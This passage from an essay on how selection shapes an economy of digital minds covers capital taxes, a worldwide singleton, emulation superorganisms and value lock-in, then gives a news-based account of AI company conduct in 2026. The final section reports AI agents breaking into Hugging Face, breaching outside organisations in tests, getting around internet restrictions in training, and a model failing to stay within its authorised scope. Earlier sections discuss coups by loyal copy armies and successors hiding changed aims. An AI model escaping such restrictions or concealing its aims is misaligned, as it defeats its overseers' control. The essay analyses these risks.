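Owners who save the most would still gain wealth share, whether they were people, funds or A-corps. Trammell and Patel recommend a tax on capital with rates that rise steeply with the size of the fortune. A flat tax wouldn't be enough, because if human wealth grows by 25% a year and the digital funds' wealth by 29%, taking 2% of both at the end of the year leaves the funds catching up just as fast. To hold the funds' share steady, their tax rate would have to be about 3 percentage points higher than people's.

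Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. But an agent that never dies, or a trust that never ends, leaves no inheritance to tax.

Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rule like the one for American foundations. If everyone had to spend at least 5% of their wealth each year, the funds could no longer outgrow people by saving more. They call the rule a "somewhat ham-fisted" tax of 100% on saving above a limit, and they note that owners might spend the money on things close to investment, such as research. Digital agents could do this even more easily. If an agent buys hardware to run more copies of itself, it is hard to tell whether the purchase is consumption or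 investment.

These measures would slow growth. In today's economy, long-run growth comes mainly from better technology, so saving less makes people poorer but doesn't permanently reduce the growth rate. In an automated economy, savings pay for machines that build more machines, so saving less does permanently reduce it. Suppose an economy grows by 25% a year, and a tax that moves money from savers to spenders reduces this to 20%. After 20 years, the economy is 38 times its original size instead of 87 times. People might well accept this if every country had the tax, but if only some did, a country without it would have an economy more than twice the size of one that started equal and adopted it.

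Trammell and Patel give three reasons why owners could escape a national tax more easily in such an economy. First, they could move their capital faster. Owners move capital by letting old equipment wear out and investing elsewhere, and high returns speed up the new investment. Equipment that lost 5–10% of its value a year took 7 to 14 years to lose half its value, but graphics chips lose about 30% a year, so they take about two years. Second, factories that don't need skilled workers can go almost anywhere. Third, new technology may let owners put machines in international waters or in space, beyond any government's jurisdiction.

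Governments have sometimes overcome tax competition. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. This worked because Switzerland needed American business far more than America needed Swiss banks. A tax haven full of self-reproducing factories might not need business from any other country, so a similar threat might not work. Trammell and Patel have only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises.

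Digital owners could also defeat a progressive tax by copying themselves. A fund worth $1 billion could split into 1,000 funds of $1 million, each taxed at the lowest rate. Tracing every fund to a human owner, as A-corps would require, would prevent this if humans were the real owners. Trammell and Patel point out that if policy capped income inequality, the future might belong to whoever had the most children. A digital mind can make a thousand copies in an afternoon, so giving every digital mind an equal share would reward the ones that copied themselves fastest. Redistribution would therefore also require control over copying.

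### A single authority for the world

Controls on copying and taxes on capital both fail if one country can profit by staying out. This is why Bostrom concluded in 2004 that only a single worldwide authority, which he calls a "singleton", could hold selection back. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, but it would have to be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy.

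A singleton could change what competition rewards without forbidding competition. In the earlier example, a tax that cut the growth factor of the musical agents' rivals by a tenth, from 2.0 to 1.8, would let the musicians keep their share of the population. If some region escaped the tax, agents there would still multiply by 2.0 and eventually crowd out the rest. The singleton's authority would therefore have to cover everyone and begin before any group grew strong enough to refuse it.

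Selection might also continue inside the authority. If its officials compete for promotion, the posts will go to whoever is best at winning them, and after many rounds the officials may care about little besides promotion. Digital minds make this problem easier to solve, but anyone who wants to compete against the authority or seize control of it can use the same solution.

### Groups of copies that share their aims

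Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a possible way to hold selection back. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group. The group's founders might test one emulation thoroughly for loyalty, save its state and start every worker from that copy. Each worker would do its job for a limited period and then accept deletion, so it would have little time to develop aims of its own.

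Starting each new worker from the same saved state suppresses selection inside the group. Some copies may do better than others, but none passes on what made it different. A selfish habit that one copy picks up disappears when the group deletes that copy. In the Price equation, the covariance between copying and an inherited trait is zero because the inherited trait doesn't vary.

Competition between groups would become fiercer. A group whose members trust one another completely needs few guards and auditors, and it can delete thousands of workers when demand falls. Ordinary emulations that refuse deletion would struggle to compete. A whole group also succeeds or fails along with its saved state, so if music slows growth, the musical groups shrink just as the musical agents did. Shulman warned that such capable, well-coordinated groups could be more likely to override human values. An army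 of copies of one loyal soldier, for example, might contain nobody who would refuse to join a coup.

He also thought that superorganisms could help solve global coordination problems. Two rival countries might both trust inspectors copied from an emulation they had tested together. Ten large groups could also reach an agreement more easily than ten million separate agents. But the agreement would be between the groups, and people would benefit only if the groups cared about them.

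### Institutions that make almost no errors

A durable superorganism could preserve its founders' aims long after their deaths. This would be a form of lock-in, in which nobody can change a set of values or institutions for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make this technically possible for almost any set of values. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution to do this and let it defend itself, it could pursue the same agenda for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

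Human institutions drift because their members die, their successors read the founding documents differently, and new generations want something else. An institution of digital minds could store complete minds as well as documents. If the rules didn't cover a case, officials could start a saved copy of a founder and ask what she had meant. They could also compare current officials with their saved originals and restart any that had changed.

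Ordinary computing methods can protect the stored minds from damage. For example, if each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in any year, the institution can compare the copies every year and repair any that differ from the majority.

| Number of stored copies | Average time until a majority fails in the same year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years |
| 3 | 330,000 years |
| 5 | 100 million years |
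| 7 | 29 billion years |

These times assume that the copies fail independently. They would be much shorter if one attacker could reach all seven copies, or if the program that compares them had a fault. Storage also doesn't help an institution that needs smarter officials to deal with new threats, because a newly designed successor might not share the old aims and might be clever enough to hide the difference. Lock-in is therefore most plausible for an institution that has no serious rivals left and can safely stop improving.

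Stored minds would preserve mistakes as reliably as good ideas. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Congress banned these imports as soon as that protection expired. If the slave traders of 1787 had been able to appoint incorruptible copies of themselves to guard the clause, nobody could have counted on the next generation to reconsider it.

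A global authority could make a lasting mistake without intending cruelty. It might decide that digital minds can't suffer, or that they all can, and be wrong. If countries were competing, one of them would probably try another policy and the others could see how it went, but under a single worldwide policy there would be no alternative to compare it with.

People might limit the danger by locking in very little. An authority could ban self-replicating agents, leave everything else to national governments, and need a fresh vote every ten years to continue. But it would need more force than any government that might resist, even to enforce one rule on everybody. Its founders would have to trust the most powerful organisation in history to stay within its mandate and disband if it lost the vote. Staffing it with copies of digital minds that can't be bribed would make this more believable, if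 the people who first tested those minds had chosen well and hadn't favoured themselves.

Weaker measures carry less of this risk. If lineage records or a capital tax work badly, voters can repeal them. But these measures would only slow selection, not end it, and only for as long as the leading countries and companies cooperated.

### How AI companies behaved in 2026

Nobody can yet test these proposals on an economy of digital minds, but in 2026 the leading AI companies had to decide whether to hold back while competing with one another. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

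The summer's training pauses followed accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither company stayed behind for long. Anthropic released a new model on September 1, according to 9to5Mac, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later.

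On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this commitment. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

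OpenAI then took a more expensive step, and by September 25 it had paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got around restrictions on internet access during training. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

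OpenAI rejected a product because it had a trait that made it harder to control, which is the best evidence from 2026 that a company can act as a breeder under competition. Its rivals didn't wait, since Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, although Google restricted access at first. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, including public embarrassment and a Senate investigation. Its restraint resembles an airline's after a crash, so it is little evidence of whether a company would give up a profitable trait whose harm was slow or hard to trace.

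On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. No Chinese company signed it, though Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed four days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks.

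If the auditors are independent and publish what they find, the accord could make it harder for a company to hide dangerous behaviour from its rivals and customers. But the accord gives nobody the power to stop a company that decides to go ahead. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo, but a few days earlier Trump had said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".
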